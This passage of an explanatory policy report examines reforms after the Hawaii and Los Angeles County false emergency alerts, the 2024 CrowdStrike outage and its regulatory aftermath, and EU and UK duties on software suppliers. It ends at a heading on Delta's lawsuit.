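Congress enacted a version of both ideas in December 2019, as section 1756 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system*, is less strict than the bill on missile alerts but stricter on everything else.

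From 18 April 2020, authority to send a missile alert through IPAWS "shall reside primarily with the Federal Government". The word "primarily" replaced the bill's "solely". The secretary of homeland security may delegate this authority to a state, but only after reporting to Congress that a federal alert would be infeasible or against the interests of national security. The secretary had until mid-June 2020 to send that report. Once a threat is verified, the president may activate the system, and FEMA must promptly notify the state so it can protect its residents.

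This change moves the decision closer to the source of launch information. In 2018 HI-EMA could send a missile alert but depended on the military to learn of a launch. When HI-EMA told Pacific Command at 8:10 that there had been no launch, Pacific Command already knew. A federal officer with access to the military's data should be harder to fool with a recording.

The change also means a false missile alert can start from fewer places, but a federal mistake could reach more than one state. Federal officials have little experience to draw on, since the government has never issued a national alert except in tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts*.

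The second part of section 1756 required FEMA to write, within a year, minimum requirements for governments that use IPAWS. These must include annual training and recertification, a way to test software without accidentally sending a live alert, and procedures for informing the public after a false alert.

One clause comes close to a two-person rule. It requires FEMA to set procedures for "the initiation, or prohibition on the initiation, of alerts" by a single person, whether authorised or not. Because of the word "or", FEMA must address the question but may decide to let one authorised person send an alert alone.

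Section 1756 sets stricter rules for software. FEMA must set up a process to test each product in its own laboratory and to certify the product's cybersecurity and developers. Developers must give FEMA a copy of every new version before any government uses it. These pre-release checks go further than anything US regulators require for a broker's trading code. If FEMA carries them out fully, a product with no cancel function should not reach a county.

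Under the law, any agreement FEMA signs more than 60 days after issuing these requirements must also comply with them, and FEMA must review older agreements. States get "a reasonable amount of time" to adjust. The arrangement's weakness is that the 60 days don't begin until FEMA issues the requirements.

Progress has been slow. The statutory deadline was December 2020, but more than five years later the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) said only that FEMA had "taken steps to develop" requirements and guidance, an annual recertification programme, and a certification programme for alert software. It said this work depended on available funding.

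### Who must report a false alert

The FCC first dealt with false alerts in a July 2018 order, which also supported local alert tests and public service announcements. Hawai'i Free Press reprinted the FCC's press release in *The FCC is changing up the country's emergency alert system* (2018). Section 9201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 gave the FCC 180 days to adopt rules that would, among other things, let governments report false alerts.

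The FCC adopted rules for reporting false alerts in June 2021. Under the rule text in its *Emergency Alert System, Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2021), a broadcaster, cable company or satellite operator that learns it has transmitted a false alert must email the FCC within 24 hours. A government that learns of one is only "encouraged" to send an email. The government provisions took effect on 6 June 2022, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Compliance Dates* (2022).

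| Who | What the rules say | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters, cable and satellite operators | Must report false EAS alerts to the FCC | 24 hours after learning of the alert |
| State, local, tribal and territorial governments | May report false EAS and WEA alerts to the FCC | None |
| FEMA | Must report governments' false alerts to Congress | 15 days after the alert |

The duty to report therefore falls on companies that pass alerts along automatically, while the government that made the mistake and knows why it happened does not have to report anything. In Hawaii, a television station could have told the FCC what time it broadcast the warning, but it could not have explained the recording or the missing supervisor.

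To keep the government channel simple, the FCC declined to define a false alert or to list what a report must contain. It feared that paperwork would deter governments from reporting. It only suggested details to include, such as the time, place, wording and sender. This may bring in more reports than a long form would, but reports in different formats are harder to compare.

Section 1756 requires FEMA to report a false alert to Congress within 15 days of the alert, covering its cause, the number of people affected and any efforts to limit the harm. But FEMA may not know about the alert. In 2018 the inspector general found that FEMA kept no official record of mistakes and usually heard of one only when an alerting authority called for help. Congress seems to have recognised the problem, since section 1756 also required FEMA to examine whether its watch centres could be notified of state alerts.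 A simpler solution would be to make governments report their own false alerts to FEMA as a condition of using IPAWS.

These reports can help other governments avoid the same mistake, but they can't stop or correct an alert, since even the fastest may arrive a day later. The FCC adopted another alerting order in 2026, after Los Angeles County's false alert in 2025.

### Why the two-person rule is still only advice

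The FCC's final report, *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018), recommends but does not require that state and local agencies have more than one credentialed person validate messages for all tests, missile alerts, and other high-impact alerts that affect a significant percentage of the population.

The FCC could not simply turn this advice into a rule for Hawaii because its authority over alerts extends mainly to the companies that carry them. The 2006 executive order behind IPAWS required the FCC to ensure that communications systems can transmit alerts, and made the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, responsible for common alerting procedures. The FCC can fine a radio station for breaking its rules, but it does not supervise a state's warning officers. After Hawaii's false alert, it offered states its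 recommendations, a webinar and a roundtable.

The FCC does have one indirect route, which is its approval of each state's EAS plan. A state committee writes the plan, which contains guidelines for emergency officials as well as broadcasters. An advisory committee paper published by the FCC (2019) recommended requiring these state committees to define protocols that reduce human error in starting an alert. It also recommended requiring standard changes to alert software. In 2021 the FCC adopted a much weaker requirement, that each state committee certify it had met at least once in the past year to review its plan.

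FEMA is in a stronger position because it controls access to IPAWS. Section 1756 appears to let it refuse to sign an agreement with any government that allows one person to send a statewide alert alone. But FEMA still leaves such procedures to each government. Its page *Alerting Authorities* describes the sender as "an individual person at the keyboard" who follows the authority's own plans and policies.

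FEMA has reason to be careful about adding conditions for using IPAWS. Congress has not authorised it to make states or local governments use the system, so each new condition may persuade some of them to stay out. The software and staff already cost more than some small jurisdictions can afford. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, local authorities with access to IPAWS covered only 70% of the US population. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send an alert, which takes time. Some governments use commercial systems instead, but many residents never sign up for them.

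A second approval also takes time. Suppose a tanker leaks chlorine at 3 a.m. near 400 homes, and the county has one dispatcher on duty. Waking a colleague to approve the evacuation alert might take six minutes, and the gas would reach the first houses in that time. For that county, the delay is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, which would wake 400 households unnecessarily.

A statewide alert is different because one mistake can frighten more than a million people, and a state agency is more likely to have two officers on duty. FEMA could therefore base the rule on how many people an alert would reach. For example, it could require a second officer's approval for alerts reaching more than 100,000 people and let one officer send smaller ones. The second officer could approve from home. This would follow the FCC's 2018 recommendation for live alerts and add a population threshold,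 which the recommendation lacks.

The software would also have to enforce the rule. With only a written policy, an officer in a hurry can send the alert before telling a colleague. Software that blocks an alert until two people have logged in with separate credentials makes this much harder, though two officers can still share their passwords. Section 1756 already directs FEMA to set both the procedures and the "technology capabilities" for alerts by a single person, so FEMA could include such a feature in its certification of alert software.

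## Would the new alert rules have prevented Los Angeles County's false alert of 2025?

The new rules would probably not have prevented the false alert. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning for one wildfire to phones across the whole county, although the operator had selected the right area. A two-person rule would not have helped, because a second officer would have approved the same correct selection. Of the reforms that followed Hawaii's false alert, FEMA's testing of alert software was the most likely to catch the fault, but FEMA had not fully set it up.

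### A warning for West Hills

The Kenneth Fire broke out in West Hills two days after the much larger Palisades and Eaton fires. County staff wrote the warning in Genasys ALERT, commercial software in which an operator picks evacuation zones from a map prepared in advance. The software is then meant to pass the message to IPAWS with a polygon, the outline of the area where phones should receive it. At 3:56 p.m. the message went out without its polygon. It went to nearly 10 million people, according to the Office of Rep. Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), which summarises the Long Beach congressman's inquiry.

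The wording made the mistake worse. The message announced an evacuation warning "for your area" but named neither the fire nor a place, according to CNN's copy of the text, published by KEYT. People as far away as Long Beach and Catalina Island received it, LAist reported. Replacing "your area" with "West Hills" would have added one character to a message that used about 320 of the 360 available.

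The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds, compared with five minutes in Hawaii. As in Hawaii, cancelling the alert did not inform people who had already received it that it was wrong. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, clarifying that the warning was for the Kenneth Fire only.

Phones kept sounding that night, and LAist described a second false alarm at 4:24 a.m. In an email quoted in 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*, the county complained of countywide alerts "throughout the night", although it had no active alerts. From 10 January, the county asked the state to send its phone alerts. It returned to Genasys on 30 January.

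### Two faults and a disputed cause

It is still unclear why the polygon disappeared. Genasys blames a local network disruption and says this "wasn't a software failure". It also says the operator set up the alert correctly and that every other channel sent it to the right area. The Office of Rep. Robert Garcia calls the disappearance a software failure, partly because the program did not warn staff that the polygon was missing.

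In its reply to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that Genasys had traced the fault to version 2 of its user interface but could not reproduce it. Both explanations could be true, since a lost connection might have exposed a bug in the interface. Even if the network failed, the software should not have sent an incomplete message.

The claim of a network disruption still rests on the vendor's account. Garcia's report suggested that McChrystal Group, the consultancy reviewing the county's alerts, might investigate it. The final review did not mention the false alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official explained that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires.

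The repeat messages seem to have been a separate problem, because some came from other alerting authorities. The county at first suspected cell towers coming back online after losing power. Garcia's inquiry instead attributed the repeats to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a unique number for each message. The FCC (2026) found that one mobile carrier gives the same alert a different number on each generation of its network. A phone that moves from 5G to 4G may therefore display an old alert as if it were new. The FCC considers this a possible source of some of the repeats.

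### Testing the reforms made after Hawaii

A second officer could have caught the error only by seeing something the first officer did not, and the county knew of nothing unusual on the operator's screen. A rule requiring a second approval only for alerts above a population threshold could also have failed. If the software counted the people in the selected zone, the number would have been too small to require a second approval.

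A preview has the same weakness if it shows only what the operator entered. To catch this fault, it would have to show the message the software was about to send or, better, the message IPAWS had received. The operator would then have seen an outline of the whole county, or no outline.

The county had a cancel function and used it quickly, but, as in Hawaii, the alert had already gone out. A correction template that needed only the name of the fire would have helped more, because staff might have sent the correction in two or three minutes instead of 20.

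Counties can choose whether to report false alerts to the FCC. A report would have come too late to prevent Los Angeles County's false alert, but it could have helped other users of the Genasys platform, which the company says include agencies in 39 states. A report about faulty software is useful to everyone who runs it, unlike a report about one officer's misunderstanding, which mostly helps that officer's agency.

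The software testing that Congress ordered in 2019 could have caught the problem, but FEMA's certification programme for such software was still unfinished in May 2025, Garcia's office reported. An ordinary laboratory test might have missed the fault that made the polygon disappear, since Genasys itself could not reproduce it. But a tester would only have needed to submit a message without a polygon and watch what the software did.

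### Refuse the alert or send it to everyone?

On 9 January, the alert went to everyone in the county because it had no polygon. This design is defensible because a warning that reaches too many people is usually less dangerous than one that reaches nobody, and networks are most likely to fail during a disaster. If the software had rejected the Kenneth Fire warning without notifying anyone, people near the fire might not have known to prepare.

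But broadcasting to everyone has drawbacks too. People who are in no danger may evacuate and block roads that others need. They may also ignore the next alert or turn alerts off. KNX News reported that local officials broadly acknowledged that the false alert had made later warnings less credible.

Refusing an alert is much less dangerous if the operator finds out at once. Suppose 20,000 people live in the target zone, and the operator sees an error message and resends the alert one minute later. Refusing the alert delays their warning by that minute. Broadcasting it avoids the delay but wrongly warns about 9.98 million other people, who wait 20 minutes for a correction.

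It would therefore be better to require the software to reject a blank target area and notify the operator immediately. An operator who wants to alert the whole county, for example because the polygon keeps failing, should have to select "entire county". The software could then distinguish a deliberate countywide alert from one whose target area is missing by mistake.

The county described a weaker safeguard, a software warning that an alert is about to go countywide. This should work better than the prompt in Hawaii, where the officer wanted to send the missile alert and clicked "yes". An operator who had selected one neighbourhood would know that a countywide alert was wrong. However, the warning will appear only if the software detects the missing polygon before sending the message. Nobody can confirm that it would, because nobody has reproduced the original error.

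Genasys says it also added checks that the location data match before any alert goes out, and that its changes went live within 48 hours. A check at IPAWS would be more reliable because it would not depend on the software that failed. For example, IPAWS could send back the area it received and release the alert only if that area matched the operator's selection.

### The cost of delay

Regulators have to weigh any extra check against the harm from late warnings, which was severe that same week. The Palisades and Eaton fires killed more than 30 people. An Associated Press analysis found that some Altadena neighbourhoods received evacuation orders long after houses there had burned down (Insurance Journal, 2025).

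McChrystal Group's review found that the county needed 20 to 30 minutes to turn an evacuation decision into a public alert, down from 30 to 60 minutes under the old system. Fire and sheriff's officers chose the area and told a county representative at the command post, who phoned or texted a colleague at the emergency operations centre. That colleague entered the details and sent the alert. Genasys claims a much larger improvement, from 40–60 minutes to an average of six, but it has a commercial interest in the result. McChrystal's figure is more credible because it fits the records of the Eaton Fire.

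Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) gives those times for Altadena west of Lake Avenue. Commanders began considering evacuation there at 2:18 a.m. on 8 January. The zones they chose reached the operations centre at about 3:00, and the orders went out at 3:25. Choosing the zones and passing them on took about 42 minutes, and preparing and sending the alert took about another 25.

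Whether commanders should have acted earlier is disputed. McChrystal had reported that shortly before midnight, more than three hours before the order, firefighters suggested evacuating the area. Citygate concluded that the messages concerned Sierra Madre, on the other side of the fire, and McChrystal issued an amendment to its review in May 2026. Citygate's defence of the commanders deserves some caution because the fire department had requested the investigation. But the dispute does not affect the 25 minutes, which also appear in the county's summary of McChrystal's timeline.

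A second approval could have added little to those 25 minutes. If a colleague in the same room had needed one minute to check the alert, the wait would have been 26 minutes. Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Only four employees had trained on Genasys when the fires began, and keeping two on duty through three daily shifts takes at least six. An automatic check of the target area would need no extra staff and almost no time.

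The county could save more time by letting its representative at the command post enter the zones directly. But this would let people send alerts from more places, often under pressure, so the software's own checks would matter more.

### What the FCC ordered and proposed in 2026

The FCC's new rules mainly address a different danger, that an outsider will send a false alert. To stop criminals or foreign governments from hijacking the system, the FCC's order of 25 June 2026, in *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), requires broadcasters, cable companies and other EAS participants to improve their cybersecurity against specific kinds of attack. The order also ended work on a broader 2022 proposal, which would have made EAS participants and mobile carriers certify every year that they had a cybersecurity plan.

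None of this would have stopped the Kenneth Fire alert, which came from an authorised county and went wrong on mobile phones.

A further proposal, published on 31 July 2026, would stop broadcasters from transmitting internet alerts that have no digital signature. Broadcasters must already reject internet alerts with an invalid signature, but they may still transmit unsigned ones. To sign a message, the sender's software computes a short fingerprint of it and encrypts the fingerprint with a private key that only the sender holds. The recipient uses a matching public key to check who signed the message and whether anyone has changed it since. IPAWS already signs every alert it issues.

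Signatures could cause equipment to reject or delay a genuine alert. This risk seems small for alerts that arrive over the internet. In the 2023 national test, only 23 of 20,682 EAS participants (about 0.1%) reported problems with the signature. Signatures would be harder to add to the older system, in which stations pick up alerts from one another's broadcasts. An advisory committee estimated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds. If every station in a chain of five added that delay, the last station's audience would wait an extra 43 seconds. The FCC has asked for comments on adding signatures to the older system but has not proposed a specific rule.

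A signature proves who sent an alert, not that the alert is correct. Hawaii's false missile warning came from a real alerting authority. In December 2025, the US Geological Survey's early warning system sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near the California-Nevada border that never happened. The alert reached people hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *False Earthquake Alert*, 2025). A valid signature would have confirmed only that the alert came from the Geological Survey.

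IPAWS requires alerting authorities to sign their messages, which offers a clue about where the Los Angeles alert lost its polygon. If the county's signature covered the whole message, removing the polygon on the way to IPAWS would have invalidated the signature. The polygon therefore probably disappeared before the software signed the message, which would place the fault inside Genasys's system or in a connection it relied on. IPAWS records could help settle this.

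Two other FCC proposals would help with side effects of the false alert. A universal message number would let phones recognise repeated alerts, even after changing networks. The other proposal would end some exceptions to the FCC's rule that carriers may overshoot a target area by no more than a tenth of a mile. This might have spared people outside the county, such as those in Newport Beach who apparently received the warning. It would not have helped anyone inside the county, because carriers had no smaller target area.

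The FCC left IPAWS out of these proceedings because FEMA runs it. The FCC can make a television station reject an unsigned alert, but only FEMA or Congress could require IPAWS to reject an alert with a blank target area. More than 2,000 alerting authorities now use IPAWS, about twice as many as in 2018, so this check could protect far more people than fixing one vendor's software.

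## What changed after Congress questioned CrowdStrike about kernel-level updates?

Congress does not appear to have passed any law on security updates since a House subcommittee questioned CrowdStrike on 24 September 2024. The company had already introduced a staged rollout for content updates by then. Microsoft has had more influence than Congress. It now requires security vendors to release updates gradually, and it is building a way for their software to run outside the Windows kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

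### How one extra field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's sensor, the program it installs on customers' computers, compares activity on the machine with rules that describe attacks. Content updates deliver new rules in numbered files. File 291, which CrowdStrike updated on 19 July 2024, contains rules for detecting attackers who misuse the connections Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the new version crashed the computers that received it.

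CrowdStrike had introduced this type of rule in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 fields for a rule to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. At first the mismatch did no harm because every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read that field.

One of the two rules that CrowdStrike added on 19 July required a particular value in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It took whatever was in memory just after the list as the address of the missing value, then tried to read from that address, which was invalid. Windows closes an ordinary program that does this, but CrowdStrike's code was running in the kernel, so Windows stopped the whole computer.

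Several checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st field. Before release, a program named the Content Validator checked the new file against a definition that listed 21 values. The file passed because it matched the definition, but the sensor's code mistakenly supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had also stress-tested one sample rule when it created this type of rule, but it did not repeat the test for each later rule.

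Outside certification had a similar gap. Each new version of the sensor goes through a Microsoft certification program with the content files current at the time, but files that CrowdStrike releases afterwards do not. CrowdStrike describes these files as configuration data, not code. That distinction justified lighter checks only if data could not crash the sensor.

### Why the withdrawal did not repair the machines

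Meyers told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike was releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day, and the faulty one went "to all customers in one session", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Only Windows machines online during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the update could receive it. It still affected 8.5 million machines, an average of about 109,000 a minute.

When CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file, it put a good version on its servers. To download it, a crashed computer had to restart and stay running long enough to connect, but the sensor loads early in start-up and could crash the computer again before it connected. A CrowdStrike support notice, reposted by OEMDrivers, told customers to try restarting, with a wired connection if possible. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a limited mode and delete the faulty file. On many encrypted machines,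 that person also needed a recovery key.

This manual work explains why 78 minutes of exposure led to days of repairs. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. At 15 minutes per server, that would take 10,000 hours, or 100 hours for each of 100 technicians. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair method on 22 July, three days after the crash.

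More than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The second figure is close to normal, since the number of sensors online usually varies by about 1% from week to week. Both figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was for affected customers. If CrowdStrike had 20 million Windows sensors, for example, 3% offline would mean 600,000 machines, or about 7% of the 8.5 million that crashed. ITPro reported that some companies needed weeks to recover fully.

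### What CrowdStrike fixed

CrowdStrike's analysis of 6 August 2024 matched each weakness with a change.

| Weakness | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The definition and the sensor's code had different numbers of fields | CrowdStrike's build tools compare the two | 27 July |
| The sensor could read past the end of a list | The sensor checks the list's length first | Written 25 July, due to reach all customers by 9 August |
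| Tests accepted any value in the 21st field | Tests use specific values in every field | By 6 August |
| The Content Validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values | It rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not test every new rule | It tests each one before release | By 6 August |
| All customers received new rules at once | CrowdStrike releases them in stages, and customers can delay them | By 6 August |

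Any of the first five changes would probably have prevented this crash. But the first four mainly address mismatched fields and similar errors, and the next faulty update may contain a different mistake. A staged rollout can still limit the damage.

Under the new procedure, CrowdStrike first sends a rule to a small test group. It collects data for a set time, then either sends the rule to a larger group or, if something goes wrong, withdraws it. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed on 19 July, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. This approach suits the July fault well because affected machines crashed soon after they received the file, but a fault that appears only on the last day of the month could pass through every stage unnoticed.

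A crashed computer cannot report the crash, so monitoring that only counts error messages might miss a faulty update. CrowdStrike would also need to check that machines in the first group still connect after they install a new rule.

Staging security updates delays protection for some customers, and a rule that arrives late cannot stop an attack that has already begun. If an update passes through four groups and waits an hour after each of the first three, the last group is protected three hours after the first. In his written testimony, Meyers said attackers were shortening the time between breaking into a network and stealing data. Hospitals and airlines therefore have to choose between getting protection early and waiting while other customers find the faults. If most of them wait, the early groups will contain too few of the unusual machines on which faults tend to appear.

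### What the subcommittee asked

The committee had asked for CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, but the company said Meyers was the appropriate witness. Mark Green, the committee's chairman, asked whether a person or an AI system had decided to release the update. Meyers replied that AI had not made any decision and that the release was part of a standard process. He did not identify anyone who had approved this particular file, which is unsurprising because CrowdStrike sent out about a dozen such updates a day.

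Representative Laurel Lee asked whether CrowdStrike could have avoided the outage by running updates in user mode, the part of Windows where ordinary programs run. Meyers defended kernel access, saying it lets the sensor see activity across the machine, block malicious activity, and resist attackers who try to switch it off. When Lee asked if it was impossible to do this work elsewhere, he called the kernel "the most effective way" under the current design of Windows. She pointed out that this did not make it the only way, and he answered that using the kernel was the industry standard.

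His answer was reasonable about Windows as it then existed, but it didn't explain why so much of the sensor's work had to happen in the kernel. Meyers's written statement listed six improvements:

- new validation checks
- broader testing
- more customer control over updates
- gradual release
- runtime checks, in which the sensor confirms that data match what it expects before using them
- reviews by two outside security firms.

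None of the six involved leaving the kernel. CrowdStrike had announced all of them in August, seven weeks before the hearing, so they were not a response to the subcommittee's questions. The hearing added a public statement that CrowdStrike had carried out the central promise. When Lee asked what else had changed besides testing and rollout, Meyers said the phased release was "the primary change".

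### What Washington did afterwards

No federal rule on how security companies release updates appears to have followed by October 2026. Green had presented the outage as a national security issue, quoting the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, who called it "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do to us". That argument could have supported binding requirements, since a foreign government that took control of such an update channel could cause a similar outage deliberately.

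Federal agencies investigated, but not mainly to set standards for updates. The Department of Transportation looked at how Delta treated its passengers after cancelling an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United. The department closed the case after finding that Delta had refunded passengers promptly and given adequate help with baggage and disabilities, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). The department told Delta to notify passengers promptly of their right to a refund.

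CrowdStrike disclosed in its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the Department of Justice and the SEC have asked it for information about the outage and about how it recorded revenue from certain customers. These requests could lead to penalties if the agencies find false statements to investors. They are unlikely to lead to a rule on how many computers should receive an untested file, because neither agency regulates security software.

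### Microsoft's conditions for security vendors

Microsoft can set conditions for security vendors without a new law because their products depend on Windows. In November 2024, it launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative and said it would require security vendors to deploy software updates gradually, according to Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive. The requirement applies to CrowdStrike and the other members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a program for security vendors that work closely with Microsoft.

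The trade site SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that members must test how they would respond to an incident, release updates to successively larger groups, and monitor the results. Staged rollouts are therefore more than a voluntary promise by CrowdStrike, since Microsoft could act against a member that abandoned them. The requirement also applies to CrowdStrike's competitors, which might otherwise advertise faster updates.

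Microsoft's public statement of the condition, however, gives no figures for how small the first group must be or how long a vendor must wait before moving to the next one. A vendor could send an update to half its customers, wait five minutes, and claim to have released it gradually. Brokers' trading limits and the EU's deployment rules for trading algorithms have the same weakness, because firms choose their own numbers.

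The condition is at least broad, covering "security product updates" of any kind. If it covered only code changes, a vendor could argue that a content update is data and therefore exempt.

Microsoft's other project is a platform that lets antivirus and similar products run in user mode. Microsoft announced a private preview for selected vendors, starting in July 2025. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) lists Bitdefender, CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure among the members of Microsoft's program, but members have not necessarily moved their products out of the kernel. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any major vendor has fully done so, or when Microsoft will require it.

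A third change, quick machine recovery, addresses the slow repairs. It lets a Windows computer that cannot start connect to the internet from its recovery mode and download a fix. This is a better form of recall than withdrawing a file because it can reach machines that have already failed. Microsoft planned to release it generally in summer 2025, and CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* reported that companies' IT administrators would have full control over it. In July 2024 it might have saved technicians from visiting many machines, but only once Microsoft had prepared a fix, and only for computers with a working connection.

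### Should security software leave the kernel?

The argument for moving security software out of the kernel is that a mistake in user mode usually stops only one program. If CrowdStrike's sensor had read its rules in user mode, trying to read the 21st value would have crashed the sensor, but the computer would probably have kept running. An airline could have continued checking in passengers, and CrowdStrike could have sent the corrected file over the internet.

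The case for keeping security software in the kernel rests mostly on stopping attackers. CrowdStrike's driver, the part of its sensor that runs in the kernel, starts before ordinary programs do, so it can catch malicious software that also starts early. It can watch files and programs across the whole machine and block a harmful program before it runs. It is also harder to remove than a user-mode program, which an intruder with administrator rights can often shut down. If security vendors left the kernel and attackers still found ways into it, the attackers would have more power over the machine than the security software.

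Whether vendors can safely leave the kernel therefore depends on what Windows offers instead. Apple began moving security products out of the Mac's kernel in 2019 by providing an official interface for monitoring and blocking activity. This shows that a user-mode product is possible, but Windows has a different design and supports a much wider range of older business software. In August 2024, CrowdStrike said it would use new Windows features as they became available, but that "significant work" remained before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver.

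Vendors could keep a small driver in the kernel to collect information and block programs, and interpret the frequently changing rules in user mode. The driver would then change only when the vendor released a new version and put it through certification. This would have contained CrowdStrike's fault while keeping most of the advantages Meyers described. It would be somewhat slower, because the driver would have to wait for a response from user mode before blocking certain activity.

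The dispute is also about competition. Microsoft sells its own security software, Defender. If it shut other vendors out of the kernel and kept Defender there, customers might conclude that only Defender could protect Windows properly. In 2009, Microsoft promised the European Commission that other security companies could use the same Windows interfaces as its own security products. After the outage, a Microsoft spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the agreement prevented the company from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off the Mac.

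This overstates the undertaking, which promises equal access rather than guaranteed access to the kernel. Microsoft could satisfy it by moving Defender to user mode as well and giving competitors the same new interface at the same time. Checking that the access is equal is harder, because Microsoft designs the interface and knows about changes before anyone else.

Dozens of outside vendors have commented on the design of the new platform, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, and Microsoft has said participation must be "equal and transparent". Even if Microsoft treats its competitors fairly, they may lose business. John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft services, told CRN that stronger protection in Windows could reduce the need for other companies' security tools. If fewer vendors remained, each one's software would run on more machines, so a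 faulty update could affect more of them.

### What leaving the kernel would not fix

Moving the sensor to user mode would reduce the damage to each machine, but not the number of machines that receive a bad file. On 19 July 2024, millions of sensors would still have stopped working. Airlines would have been better off, but the computers could have been left unprotected while they appeared to run normally, and their users might not have noticed.

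Moving security software out of the kernel also wouldn't help when a rule works as written but identifies the wrong target. In April 2010, an update from the security company McAfee caused its software to misidentify an essential Windows file as a virus and remove it. Many computers running Windows XP lost their network connections or kept restarting. A user-mode product that can quarantine files could cause the same problem. CrowdStrike's staged rollout is meant to catch these errors too, since its staff look for sudden increases in false detections.

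Similar failures also happen outside the Windows kernel. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which manages traffic for a large number of websites, made a small change that caused a configuration file used to detect bots to grow larger than expected. The file spread across Cloudflare's network and caused crashes, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. As at CrowdStrike, an automated system quickly delivered data that the receiving software could not handle. Checking the file's size before release, or sending it to a few servers first, would have addressed this problem.

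The two reforms work best together. A staged rollout keeps most customers from receiving a faulty file, and running security software in user mode makes recovery easier for the customers in the first group. Of the two, the staged rollout would do more to limit how far a single faulty update spreads, because it works for kernel crashes, false detections and oversized files.

### Binding duties in the EU and UK

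European governments have gone further than the United States in regulating technology suppliers, though none of the three main laws was in full effect at the time of the outage.

| Law | Who must comply | Duties relevant to a faulty update | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, with oversight of critical suppliers | Test and approve changes to computer systems, and report major incidents | From 17 January 2025 |
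| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to the financial sector that the Treasury designates | Manage changes systematically, test resilience, and report incidents | Rules in force since 1 January 2025, but only after designation |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Provide secure updates and report serious security incidents | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

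DORA affects software suppliers mainly through the requirements it places on their customers. A bank must record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems, including software changes, in proportion to the risk. This is hard to do if a supplier sends files straight to the bank's computers a dozen times a day. The law therefore gives banks a reason to demand the kind of control over content updates that CrowdStrike began to offer after the outage. A bank could, for instance, let its office laptops receive an update two hours before its payment servers do.

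The EU's financial supervisors can also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical to the financial sector. They can inspect a supplier, recommend changes, and fine it for withholding information. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using it. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. CrowdStrike was not on the list, so it was not subject to this direct oversight.

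The British regime puts duties on the supplier itself, which makes it the closest of the three to a rule on how to release an update. A designated supplier must manage changes to its important services in a way that limits the risk of disruption. But the regime has no effect on a supplier until the Treasury designates it, and the Treasury can do so only if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay in January 2026.

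The Cyber Resilience Act is broader because it covers products sold to any industry, including antivirus software. A manufacturer must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident affecting its product's security. But the law focuses mainly on vulnerabilities that attackers could use. Manufacturers must distribute security fixes without delay and, where appropriate, install them automatically, while letting users opt out or postpone them. This option would help cautious customers, but a manufacturer might cite the requirement to act without delay as a reason to shorten its staged rollout.

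The law's requirements for fixes do not clearly apply to new detection rules, because these rules do not repair a weakness in the product. Regulators could clarify that a manufacturer may release an update in stages and that the same standard covers content files. They could allow faster releases when an attack is already under way, as long as the manufacturer first runs the file on its own machines.

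None of these laws guarantees compensation for a business such as Delta. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let individuals claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but do not let an airline claim for cancelled flights. Business customers still depend mostly on their contracts and national law.

### What Delta's lawsuit could establish

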